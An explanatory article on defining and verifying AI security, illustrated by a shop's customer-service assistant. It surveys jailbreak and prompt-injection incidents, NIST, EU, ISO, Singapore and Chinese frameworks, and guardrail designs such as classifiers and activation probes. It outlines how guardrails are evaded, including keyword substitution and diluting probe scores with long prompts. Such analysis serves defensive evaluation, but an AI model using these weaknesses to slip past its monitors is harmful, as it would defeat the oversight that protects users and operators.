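# Security as a verifiable property of AI systems

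## What "secure" means for an AI system

Responsible-AI frameworks are laws, standards and sets of principles that list the properties an AI system should have. Most include security, along with fairness, transparency and privacy. In computing generally, a system is secure to the extent that it keeps working as its owner intends when someone tries to make it do otherwise. In AI, the word has come to cover several different things. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) observe in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that researchers, policymakers and practitioners still define it inconsistently, which makes it harder to check whether a particular system is secure.

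For example, an online shop might have a customer-service assistant built on a large language model, a program that has learnt from a great deal of text to produce replies. The shop gives the model standing instructions, access to the order database and a tool that issues refunds of up to £50. The model also reads customers' emails and suppliers' product pages. The shop's policy, its own statement of what the assistant must not do or reveal, forbids passing one customer's details to another, paying refunds outside the rules, or explaining how the shop sets its prices. Guardrails, which are rules, filters or classifiers, block or change inputs, outputs or actions that break the policy. The shop tells its customers that the assistant is secure, but as it stands, nobody could show that claim to be true or false.

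### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security traditionally has three aims. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information receive it, so the assistant fails if it gives one customer's address to another. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay as the owner intended. An attacker who obtains a refund the shop does not owe has broken integrity, even if no secret has leaked. Availability means that legitimate users can use the service when they need it. An attacker who ties up the assistant's computing power for an afternoon is attacking availability.

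*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), keeps these three, with "privacy" in place of confidentiality. It adds a fourth aim for attackers of generative AI, misuse, in which the attacker gets round restrictions that the owner has placed on the system, usually to obtain harmful material. If a customer talks the shop's assistant into writing malicious software, the attack has no obvious place in the older scheme, because the shop loses no data and other customers notice nothing.

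Robustness, as defined in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances. The assistant is robust in this sense if it copes with spelling mistakes and heavy demand before Christmas. Resilience, which NIST counts as one part of security, is the ability to return to normal after an unexpected adverse event. But researchers who study attacks on machine learning commonly use "robust" to mean able to withstand an attacker. A buyer therefore has to ask whether a vendor tested its "robust" assistant on bad spelling or against determined attackers.

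### Security and safety

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as withstanding deliberate attack. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line with a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob recomputes the checksum and compares it with the one he received. This catches accidental corruption but not an attacker who rewrites the message, because the attacker can also compute a new checksum. To detect that attack, Alice needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key that only she and Bob hold.

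An error rate measured on ordinary traffic is weak evidence of security. Noise does not adapt to the checksum, so Alice can measure how often errors go undetected and expect a similar rate next year. An attacker, however, searches for an alteration the checksum misses and then uses it every time. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) similarly argues that measures that reduce accidental harm from AI systems can still be inadequate against adversaries.

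In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight openly downloadable models on 264 hazardous requests, first in plain form and then reworked with known jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The first figure is not the rate in everyday use because the team deliberately chose requests that at least two of twelve models had already answered badly. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, perhaps because they were more resistant to jailbreaks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or refused them on appearance alone. Maple and colleagues conclude that safety and resistance to jailbreaks are related but separate properties, and their results support that.

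A system can therefore have either property without the other. If the shop's assistant misstates the returns deadline to an honest customer, it has failed without any attacker being involved. If it serves honest customers faultlessly but gives out addresses to anyone who asks cleverly, it is insecure. The two categories overlap, though. A successful jailbreak is a security failure by its cause and often a safety failure by its effect. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some writers use "safety" to cover both, including malicious use.

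### Four things called AI security

The oldest meaning of "secure" is that a system's weights and data are protected. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Much of this protection is ordinary information security, such as encryption and file permissions, but not all of it is. Vassilev and colleagues point out that even when cryptography keeps training data secret throughout training, the finished model may still reveal some of it in its answers.

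Resistance to jailbreaks is a separate matter, and so is resistance to prompt injection, in which the model reads hidden instructions, for instance in a web page, that redirect it against its user's wishes. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, while in prompt injection it is someone else, and the user is often the victim. Prompt injection is possible because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, found that text from outsiders in a bank's records could make its assistant deliver fraudulent messages to customers. Their company sells protection against such attacks, so it had an interest in finding one, but this kind of weakness is well known.

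Finally, security depends on the software around the model: identity checks, the separation of accounts, and the tools the model can use. In 2026 attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support assistant to reset the passwords. Krebs on Security (2026) traced the weakness to the assistant's password-reset procedure, and All About Cookies' *Meta's AI Chatbot Handed Hackers Your Instagram Password. Here's What to Do* reported 20,225 affected accounts in about six weeks. A jailbreak benchmark would probably have missed this weakness, because resetting passwords was part of the assistant's job and a reset request contains nothing harmful. The assistant used its own permissions on behalf of people who had no right to them, a fault that security engineers call a confused deputy.

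Real attacks often cross these lines. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a flaw, since fixed, that let data pass between ChatGPT accounts through a shared internal service. The researchers who found the flaw needed both that gap in the software and a model that would follow instructions left there.

### What each kind of evidence can reach

Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and counting failures. It is called red teaming when the testers act as attackers with the owner's permission. Both show only how the system handles the inputs tried, so any claim about other inputs is an inference.

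Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification for every input the proof covers. It requires a model of the system (S), a model of its environment (E) and the property to prove (Φ). The verifier determines whether S satisfies Φ in E. If it does not, the verifier typically produces a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which the property fails. In an automatic emergency brake, for example, S includes the brake controller, the car, its camera and the neural network that recognises objects. E is the road and everyone on it, and Φ is the requirement that the car keep a minimum distance from any object.

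All three are harder to write down than they look. Nobody has an exact definition of "pedestrian" in terms of camera pixels, so engineers can't prove that the network recognizes pedestrians correctly and have to state Φ for the whole car instead. If E allows other drivers to do anything, a crash is always possible and the proof always fails. If E includes only sensible drivers, the proof doesn't apply when someone drives recklessly.

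In security, the environment E includes the attacker. A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what access and resources they have, and what their goal is. Attackers range from those who can only send messages and read the replies to those who know everything about the model, including its weights. A proof or test result that holds for the first kind of attacker may be worthless against the second.

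Validation asks whether a system fulfils the requirements of a specific intended use. A system with a flawless proof can still fail validation if the proven property, Φ, is not what the users needed. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a standard, and its value depends on which checks the standard requires. A certificate for a company's security management shows that the company follows certain procedures, but does not necessarily cover how the model behaves under attack.

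| Meaning of "security" | Testing | Formal verification | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and data | Finds weak access controls; estimates leaks through answers | Can cover encryption and access rules, but not what a trained model gives away | Can cover how a company stores and handles them |
| Jailbreaks | The main evidence: a failure rate for the attacks tried | Lacks an exact Φ for "harmful" | Can confirm that tests took place |
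| Prompt injection | A failure rate for the attacks tried | Can cover limits on what the tools may do, but not whether the model falls for the attack | Can confirm that tests took place |
| Surrounding software | Works as for other software | Possible for critical parts, at high cost | Works as for other software |

Validation applies to all four rows because a shop and a bank may need different things from the same model. The formal verification column has wide gaps compared with cryptography, where engineers can often prove a scheme secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues report no comparable security proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and most defences are used because they appear to work, although narrower proofs about guardrail classifiers exist.

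### The shop's claim, restated

The shop's claim could specify a system, an attacker, a property and a failure rate. For example, the shop could claim that the assistant released on 1 December, with its current instructions, guardrails and tools, discloses one customer's postal address to another in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacking conversations. The attacker would be a logged-in customer who has no inside knowledge and can hold up to 100 conversations. The claim would also state that the assistant blocks fewer than 1 in 200 honest requests.

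The date matters because a new model or a changed instruction makes a new S, and it is the easiest part of the claim to get right. The attacker is harder to specify, because the shop can list only the attackers it has thought of. This claim leaves out suppliers who write product pages, so it doesn't cover prompt injection. Published benchmarks have similar limits. Maple and colleagues state that theirs tests one text message per attempt, without longer conversations or tools. The shop's assistant has both, so even if it scored very well on that benchmark, most of its exposure would remain untested.

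The limit on blocked requests exists because guardrails make two kinds of error. A false negative is a harmful request that gets through, and a false positive is a harmless one that the guardrail blocks. Either kind is easy to eliminate if the other is ignored. Maple and colleagues write that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe", and an assistant that refuses every request likewise has no false negatives.

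A failure rate means little without the number of attempts. If an attack succeeds with probability p in each conversation, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k conversations is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1 in 1,000 and k at 100, that is about 9.5%. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* gives a success rate of about 50% for prompt injection when attackers get ten attempts. If those attempts are also independent, the rate per attempt is a little under 7%, so a vendor and a critic could quote very different numbers for the same system.

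Testers can, in principle, check the leak rate. If they run about 3,000 independent attacking conversations without a leak, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, because a system that leaked at that rate would pass such a test only about one time in twenty. This confidence applies only to attacks like those in the test, and real attackers look for different ones. An alternative is to state the claim as a cost. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a domain. For models where the testers found none, it gives only a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding one, if one exists.

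Some security properties are easier to check than others. If a shop uses an AI system to answer customers, a program can check whether a reply contains another customer's address, but it can't as easily check whether "she lives above the bakery by the station" gives the address away. A program can also check whether a refund is within the £50 limit, but deciding whether the customer deserved the refund takes judgement. So does deciding whether a helpful answer about discounts has explained how the shop sets its prices.

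*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to define Φ exactly for assistants of this kind. It treats security as a relation between an action and its context. For example, a £40 refund may be right if the customer asked for it, but a breach if text on a supplier's page prompted it. An action is secure if the task is one the assistant may pursue, the action serves that task, the instructions came from an authorised source, and no information flows where the permissions forbid it. The last condition is close to ordinary access control. The others depend on oracles, idealised functions that would reveal, for example, which piece of text led the model to act. Siu and colleagues say that perfect oracles may not exist and that real defences only approximate them.

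The definition is hard to get right even on paper. Siu and colleagues give an example in which a recipe website tells a cooking assistant which payment card to use. They count this as a breach even though the purchase serves the user's task, but their combined formula allows it. The formula requires every action to serve the task, and it also permits an unauthorised source whenever the action serves the task, so the condition on sources can never fail by itself. This error can be fixed, but a system could satisfy the formula as written for every possible input and still let an unauthorised source choose the card.

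## What responsible-AI frameworks ask for on security

The shop can use existing responsible-AI frameworks to show that its assistant is secure. These frameworks, which come from governments and standards bodies, generally treat security as important but differ in what an organisation has to produce. Some require a documented process, a record that someone assessed the risks, chose protections and took responsibility for them. Some require a technical test, in which someone runs the system and reports what happened. A few set a threshold, a figure that the test result has to reach, but thresholds for security are rare.

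### NIST's definition of "secure and resilient"

NIST released its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* in January 2023 on instructions from Congress, and organisations use it voluntarily. The framework lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias managed.

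NIST calls a system secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. The definition also covers avoiding, protecting against and responding to attacks. The common concerns it names are adversarial examples (inputs altered so that the model makes a mistake), data poisoning (tampering with the data the model learns from) and the theft of models or training data through the system's interface.

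This is the traditional definition of computer security with some AI-specific attacks added, and it includes no threat model. "Unauthorised use" is also harder to apply to a language model than to a database. For example, a logged-in customer who jailbreaks a shop's assistant is authorised to talk to it, but not to use it for that purpose.

NIST holds that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic, so a good score on one characteristic does not make up for a bad score on another. It describes "highly secure but unfair systems" as undesirable, along with systems that are secure and transparent but inaccurate. If the shop's assistant never leaked an address but refused refunds more often to customers with foreign surnames, its security would not make up for the unfairness. NIST also expects the characteristics to conflict in practice, and leaves organisations to resolve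 those conflicts according to the context.

### Evaluated, but not demonstrated

The framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", NIST lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve, and the verbs differ between characteristics. The organisation should *demonstrate* that its system is valid and reliable, and that it is safe, with remaining risk no higher than the organisation has decided to tolerate. It should *evaluate and document* the system's security and resilience (Measure 2.7). The wording for fairness is almost the same as for security, and for transparency the organisation should examine and document the risks.

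A company could meet the literal wording of Measure 2.7 by attacking its own assistant, breaking it within ten minutes and documenting the result. The other functions partly make up for this. Under "manage", the company has to decide whether deployment should go ahead, plan a response to its high-priority risks and document the remaining risks for buyers and users. But the company sets its own risk tolerance, so it also chooses any pass mark.

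NIST's Measure 1.1 also requires organisations to document the characteristics they will not or cannot measure, and a later outcome covers risks for which no metric exists yet. A shop might record that it has no test for hidden instructions in supplier pages. That record would be more useful to a buyer than a high score on a test of something else.

The Playbook, a companion guide of suggested actions, gives more detail on evidence. For security, NIST suggests red teaming and tracking figures such as the rate of anomalous events, downtime, incident response time and "time-to-bypass", which is how long testers need to get past a protection. It recommends using red teams to look for gaps between claimed and actual performance, which applies directly to claims like the shop's. For fairness, the Playbook names statistical metrics, then suggests defining an acceptable level of difference between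 groups and what to do if the system exceeds it. The security list has no equivalent of those last two steps, so an organisation can follow it completely without saying how short a time-to-bypass would be too short.

NIST asks organisations to test AI systems before deployment and regularly during operation. NIST (2026) has since announced a mathematical proof in support of continuous monitoring and updating.

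### The revision

Version 1.0 remains in use while NIST revises it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these is about security, so the security outcomes may well stay the same. Other parts seem more likely to change, such as the outcome on environmental impact and the one that calls for demographic diversity among the people who assess a system's context. NIST's AI topic page, *Super intelligence*, still listed the framework when NIST last changed the page in September 2026.

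NIST has been adding documents around the framework. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a profile for generative AI, from July 2024, and a concept note on AI in critical infrastructure, from April 2026. A preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile appeared in December 2025. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the draft applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. It gives each desired outcome a priority from 1 to 3, which helps a security team decide what to do first but does not set a required level of protection.

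### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes security a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. These systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The shop's assistant probably wouldn't be classed as high-risk, but a similar assistant that screened job applicants would be.

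*Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, separates accidents from attacks. Its fourth paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests backup systems as one remedy. The fifth requires resilience against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. A supplier who plants instructions in a product page is plainly a third party. Whether a customer who jailbreaks the assistant counts as one is less clear, for the same reason as under NIST's definition, although a court would probably read the duty broadly.

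The Act does not define "appropriate" numerically. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, but that provision does not name cybersecurity. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, and Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity for which the system was tested. Providers must therefore test their systems and tell buyers something about the results, but they largely decide what counts as a good result.

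The German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, in its guide *Article 15*, separates requirements that can be checked off a list from those that need judgement in context. It puts strong and appropriate cybersecurity in the second group, along with thorough robustness testing. The guide also lists fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches, though nobody has yet fixed the level of cybersecurity required. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues found shortcomings in these provisions and a gap between the legal terms and those of machine-learning research.

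Harmonised standards are meant to close much of this gap. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows them is legally presumed to have met the matching duty. The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in 2023, including one on cybersecurity, but the work ran late. The delay was one reason for the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, which postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Until those dates, providers can use Article 15 to see what to prepare for, but regulators cannot fine them under it.

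The Act is more specific about the largest general-purpose models, which it treats as posing systemic risk. Article 55 requires their providers to carry out and document adversarial testing and to protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, but it again sets no threshold for meeting these requirements.

### Principles, management systems and process checks

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. One of the five principles covers robustness, security and safety. Under this principle, AI systems should function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions, without posing unreasonable safety or security risks. Including misuse is a strength because it covers customers who jailbreak a system, a case the other definitions handle awkwardly.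 But the Principles are a recommendation addressed largely to governments, and they do not specify what a company would have to show.

Responsible-AI frameworks often don't treat security as a separate requirement. In *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) compared several international frameworks and found that they converge on fairness, privacy, safety, accountability, transparency and human oversight. Security is not on that list, and their own framework puts it under the same heading as privacy. This is a problem for the shop, because a review of how it handles personal data would reveal very little about unearned refunds.

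ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for organisations and only indirectly for their AI systems. It describes a management system made up of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and a cycle of improvement, and an outside auditor can certify a company against it. An annex lists security, fairness and transparency among the objectives organisations may adopt. One of the standard's controls requires an organisation to define how it will verify and validate its AI systems and to set its own criteria for doing so. NIST has published a table that matches its framework to the final draft of the standard, and the table links the risk management entries to clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. A company could hold a valid certificate while its assistant gave out addresses, if the company had assessed that risk and was dealing with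 it in the prescribed way.

Singapore's AI Verify comes closer to testing the system itself. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched it in 2022 as a testing framework with open-source software, built around eleven principles. The software runs technical tests for three of them: fairness, explainability and robustness. Security is covered by process checks, in which a company answers questions about what it has done and provides documents as evidence. The robustness test is the closest to a security test, because it alters the test data and measures how far performance drops. But the original software handles models that classify or predict from tables and images, so the shop could not have run it on a language model.

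Singapore filled part of that gap in 2024 with Project Moonshot, a separate toolkit that runs benchmarks and red teaming on language models. Anyone citing "AI Verify" as evidence of security therefore needs to say which part they used, because a completed process checklist is very different from a Moonshot report. Neither has a national pass mark.

### China's pass marks

China does set numbers in GB/T 45654, a national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services that took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, but it has considerable force because providers have to pass a security assessment before they can register a public service with the authorities. It grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, and keeps that document's use of question banks and sampled answers.

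TC260-003 requires the provider to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, and to update it at least once a month. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of these questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A second bank holds at least 500 questions the model should refuse. Assessors draw 300 or more, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. A third bank holds at least 500 questions the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5%. People also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

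The limit on wrongful refusals, like the one in the shop's restated claim, is a good idea that the other frameworks lack. The other pass marks are looser than they look. On a sample of 300 questions that it should refuse, a model can answer 15 and still pass. A model that answers exactly 15 could have a true failure rate anywhere between about 3% and 8%.

The numbers also mostly measure safety rather than resistance to attack. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and the 31 risks are largely about content: political material, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. A service could therefore pass and still expose one user's data to another. The question bank may include disguised requests, but the marks do not depend on how hard anyone tried to break the model.

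| Framework | Security | Fairness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | Documented evaluation; red teaming and time-to-bypass suggested | Documented evaluation; group metrics suggested, with limits that the organisation sets | Documented examination of risks |
| OECD AI Principles | A principle; no set evidence | A principle; no set evidence | A principle; no set evidence |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Tests and technical documentation; "appropriate" level, no number | Examination of data for bias; no number | Instructions for use with required contents |
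| ISO/IEC 42001 | Documented process, open to outside audit | Documented process, open to outside audit | Documented process, open to outside audit |
| AI Verify | Process checks; attack tests only in the separate Moonshot toolkit | Technical test plus process checks; no national pass mark | Process checks; technical test for explainability |
| GB/T 45654 | Sampled answers with pass marks, mostly about content; process requirements for the rest | Discriminatory answers count as failures in the same sample | Public disclosure of a service's uses and limits |

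### Averages and adversaries

Security trails fairness in the table only partly because its tests are less developed. The usual fairness metrics and the usual security questions also involve different kinds of quantity, so better tests alone may not lead the frameworks to add security thresholds.

Suppose the shop wants to know whether its assistant treats two groups of customers alike. One common metric, demographic parity, compares how often each group gets a favourable decision. The shop takes 1,000 past refund requests from each group and finds that the assistant approves 82% in one and 79% in the other. The gap is 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. More data narrows the margin, to about 1.1 points with 10,000 requests from each group. The result will hold next month if the customers and the assistant stay much the same.

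Now suppose it wants to know whether the assistant leaks addresses. Let f(x) equal 1 if message x produces a leak and 0 otherwise. (Models usually reply with some randomness, so f(x) is actually a probability, but this changes little.) A test on ordinary traffic estimates the *average* of f over the messages customers happen to send. An attacker needs only one message for which f is 1, so security depends on the *maximum* of f over all the messages an attacker could send.

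The average chance of a leak across all messages can be close to 0 even when the maximum for any one message is 1. If ten of a million possible messages caused a leak, the average would be 1 in 100,000. Testers who tried 10,000 messages at random would have about a 90% chance of seeing no leak, but an attacker who found one of the ten would succeed every time. A single leak in testing proves that the maximum is 1, but proving that it is 0 requires trying every message or finding a mathematical argument that covers them all.

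NIST makes a similar distinction in a glossary for AI evaluation. Model testing uses a pre-defined set of prompts, while in red teaming people try to bypass an application's guardrails. Running a fixed set of known attacks is therefore model testing, even if every prompt is hostile. It produces an average over that set, and a developer can raise the score by training on those attacks or similar ones without making the system harder to break with new attacks. Monthly updates, as in China, help with this, but the people writing the new questions are still not attackers with something to gain.

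Time-to-bypass is a better fit because it measures the attacker's effort, but it depends on the testers as much as on the system. If one team needs forty hours to break the assistant and another, with better tools, needs two, the shop has learnt that the protection lasts at most two hours against a team as good as the second. Fairness metrics do not depend on the tester's skill in this way.

Fairness is still difficult. Suppose that 80 out of 100 customers in one group deserve a refund, and 60 out of 100 in another. An assistant that decided every case correctly would satisfy equalized odds, which compares error rates between groups, but it would fail demographic parity because its refund rates would differ by 20 percentage points. Someone has to choose between the two metrics, and NIST acknowledges that ideas of fairness vary between cultures and applications. An average can also conceal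 bad treatment of a small group, and a fixed dataset can mislead even without an attacker. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a commercial model for predicting sepsis, used in many hospitals, that missed 67% of the patients who had the condition.

The contrast is therefore between average-case and worst-case questions, but fairness can also be a worst-case question. The shop might promise that its assistant never treats two customers differently when only their surnames differ. A clean test on 10,000 pairs of customers would not prove this, because a single counterexample would break the promise. Security can likewise be an average-case question if the shop states which attackers it is averaging over, as it did in its restated claim. NIST (2026) provides some of the vocabulary for this in a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents, which is open for comment until 18 December and classifies attacks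 by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A percentage threshold for security would be meaningful only if it specified all three, whereas a fairness threshold needs only a metric, a dataset and a limit.

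## How guardrails are built

Under the frameworks, operators choose their own guardrails, and the large AI companies use several at once. A guardrail may check the request, the reply, both together or the model's internal state. Some guardrails are rules that look for a pattern in the text. Others are classifiers that score the text and flag it when the score passes a threshold.

### The path of one request

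Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant for another customer's address. An input check scans the message before the model processes it. If the check flags the message, the customer gets a standard refusal. Otherwise the model generates a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most chat services show each token as soon as it is ready, which engineers call streaming.

An output check can wait for the complete reply, but that keeps honest customers waiting too. It can instead score the reply while the model is producing it, and stop the stream if the score gets too high. This is quicker, but the customer has already read everything before the stop, so stopping may be too late if the reply opens with the house number and street.

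Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, the documentation for a classifier that operators can use to check inputs, outputs or both, compares the two kinds of check. An input check catches a bad request early, while an output check gives the model a chance to handle the request properly, for instance by explaining that it can't share addresses, and blocks the reply only if it is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, input checks prevented more violations than output checks but also caused more refusals.

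The operator also decides what happens after a flag. The simplest choice is to block the request. The operator can also hand it to a weaker model, as Anthropic does for some requests to Claude Fable 5. This makes sense when the danger comes from the stronger model's skill, for example in chemistry. It would do little for the shop, because a weaker model with the same access to the order database could give out the same address. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), when the company's monitor flags an action during a long task in ChatGPT, the task may pause until the user has reviewed the action. A task run through OpenAI's programming interface stops instead.

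### Keyword and pattern rules

The simplest guardrail is a rule about text. For example, the shop could block any reply that contains a postcode other than the customer's own. Such a rule takes almost no computing power to run, and anyone who reads it can predict exactly what it will do. Rules can also cover actions, and they work very well for the £50 limit on refunds.

Rules about language are much weaker, because people can say the same thing in many ways. The postcode rule would miss an address described in words. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which includes results from a public challenge to break a guarded model, lists keyword substitution among the most successful attack strategies. Word rules also block harmless text. Anthropic gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas, and a rule that blocked the word "mustard" would stop both.

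### Fine-tuned classifiers

Developers usually build a classifier that can handle paraphrase by further training an existing language model on texts labelled safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is the best-known series of these classifiers. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists the first version, from 2023, with 7 billion parameters (weights) and 13,997 training examples. Versions 2 and 3 followed in 2024, and Llama Guard 4, the newest in the list, followed in 2025 with 12 billion parameters. Alibaba trained its competing classifier, Qwen3Guard, on far more data, 1.19 million examples.

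Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows how an operator uses the Llama Guard 4 classifier. The operator fills in a template with a list of unsafe categories and the conversation, followed by an instruction to judge only the last message. The classifier outputs "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the categories violated. The fourteen categories range from violent crime to abuse of tools that run code. When the last message is the assistant's reply, the template must also include what the user asked.

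The classifier is itself a language model, so its verdict comes from the probabilities it gives to possible next words. *DARWIN* (2026) tested several of these classifiers against evolving attacks. For Google's ShieldGemma, the paper compared the probability of "Yes" (the text breaks the policy) with that of "No" and took the more probable answer. If "Yes" had a probability of 0.3 and "No" 0.2, the text counted as unsafe. An operator who wanted fewer false alarms could require a bigger margin.

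The fixed categories are a problem for the shop. Llama Guard 4 covers privacy, but it has no category for granting unearned refunds or explaining how the shop sets its prices. According to Meta's documentation, operators can rewrite the categories in the template. However, *TRACE* describes only two of the families it lists as supporting custom categories: NVIDIA's Nemotron guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. A model trained on one set of categories will accept a new set but may not apply it well.

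These classifiers make many mistakes even in their developers' own tests. In Meta's tests, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe English replies. Meta also warns that attackers may be able to manipulate the classifier in the same ways they manipulate other language models.

### Models that reason over a written policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a conventional classifier infers the boundary between allowed and disallowed content from thousands of labelled examples, without direct access to the policy it enforces. If the operator changes the policy, someone has to relabel examples and retrain the classifier.

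Gpt-oss-safeguard takes two inputs, the policy and the text to judge. It writes out its reasoning about the policy, which the operator can read, and then gives a verdict. The shop's policy could forbid replies that explain how it sets prices but allow replies that say when a sale ends. If the shop changed the policy, the new version could take effect the same day. OpenAI released the model in October 2025 in two sizes, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, and anyone can download and modify either. In March 2026 OpenAI added a set of ready-written policies, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

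Reasoning takes time and computing power. In some recent launches, OpenAI spent up to 16% of total compute on an internal version of this tool. It uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content worth reviewing, and sometimes runs the review while the conversation continues. This keeps the service quick, but the user may see a bad reply before the review finishes. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than the tool.

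This kind of guardrail would probably suit the shop best, because the shop's policy is unusual and it has few examples of violations. But the model still has to interpret phrases like "explain how it sets prices", so nobody can derive its verdicts from the policy alone.

### Probes

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations, which the model uses to predict the next token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input instead of the text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results.

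Probes add little computation because the protected model has already computed the activations they use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) gives the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe on all of these activations needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

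Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all adopted probes. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added them to its defences against cyber misuse, calling them "activation classifiers". Google uses them in Gemini for the same purpose. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes very long prompts as the main difficulty.

A common design averages the probe's scores over all tokens. Suppose a harmful request of 200 tokens sits inside 900,000 tokens of ordinary program code, and the probe gives +10 to each harmful token and −1 to each of the others. The average is about −0.998, almost the same as for the code alone. In Google's tests, a linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of attacks in long prompts. Taking the highest score instead solves that problem, but then any one of hundreds of thousands of tokens can trigger a false alarm, and one such design flagged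 82% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that averages the scores in windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to the tokens that matter most, and then takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged about 1% of the harmless long prompts.

Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) is a more recent design that learns which layers to rely on at each token. Its more elaborate variants also carry a running summary of the conversation so far, and they did better on average than one that classified each token position separately. On six benchmarks of text requests, *PGuard*'s best variants reached an average F1 score of 0.836, compared with 0.834 for the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, a separate model with 8 billion parameters. F1 combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that were correct, and 1 is perfect. On replies, the best separate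 classifier scored higher than *PGuard*, at 0.881 to 0.860. On a model with 122 billion parameters, *PGuard* increased the time needed to serve a request by 0.82% to 2.26%.

*PGuard* also indicates how early a probe can stop a reply. Of the unsafe replies the probe detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. This may be partly because the activations already reflect the harmful request, so the figure could be lower when a harmless-looking request leads to a harmful reply.

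Only someone who runs the model can attach a probe to it. If the shop rents its model through a programming interface, it never sees the activations and has to rely on whatever probe the vendor has installed. A probe also has to be fitted to a particular model, so the vendor needs a new probe for each release.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a guardrail system in commercial use. In the first paper, *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

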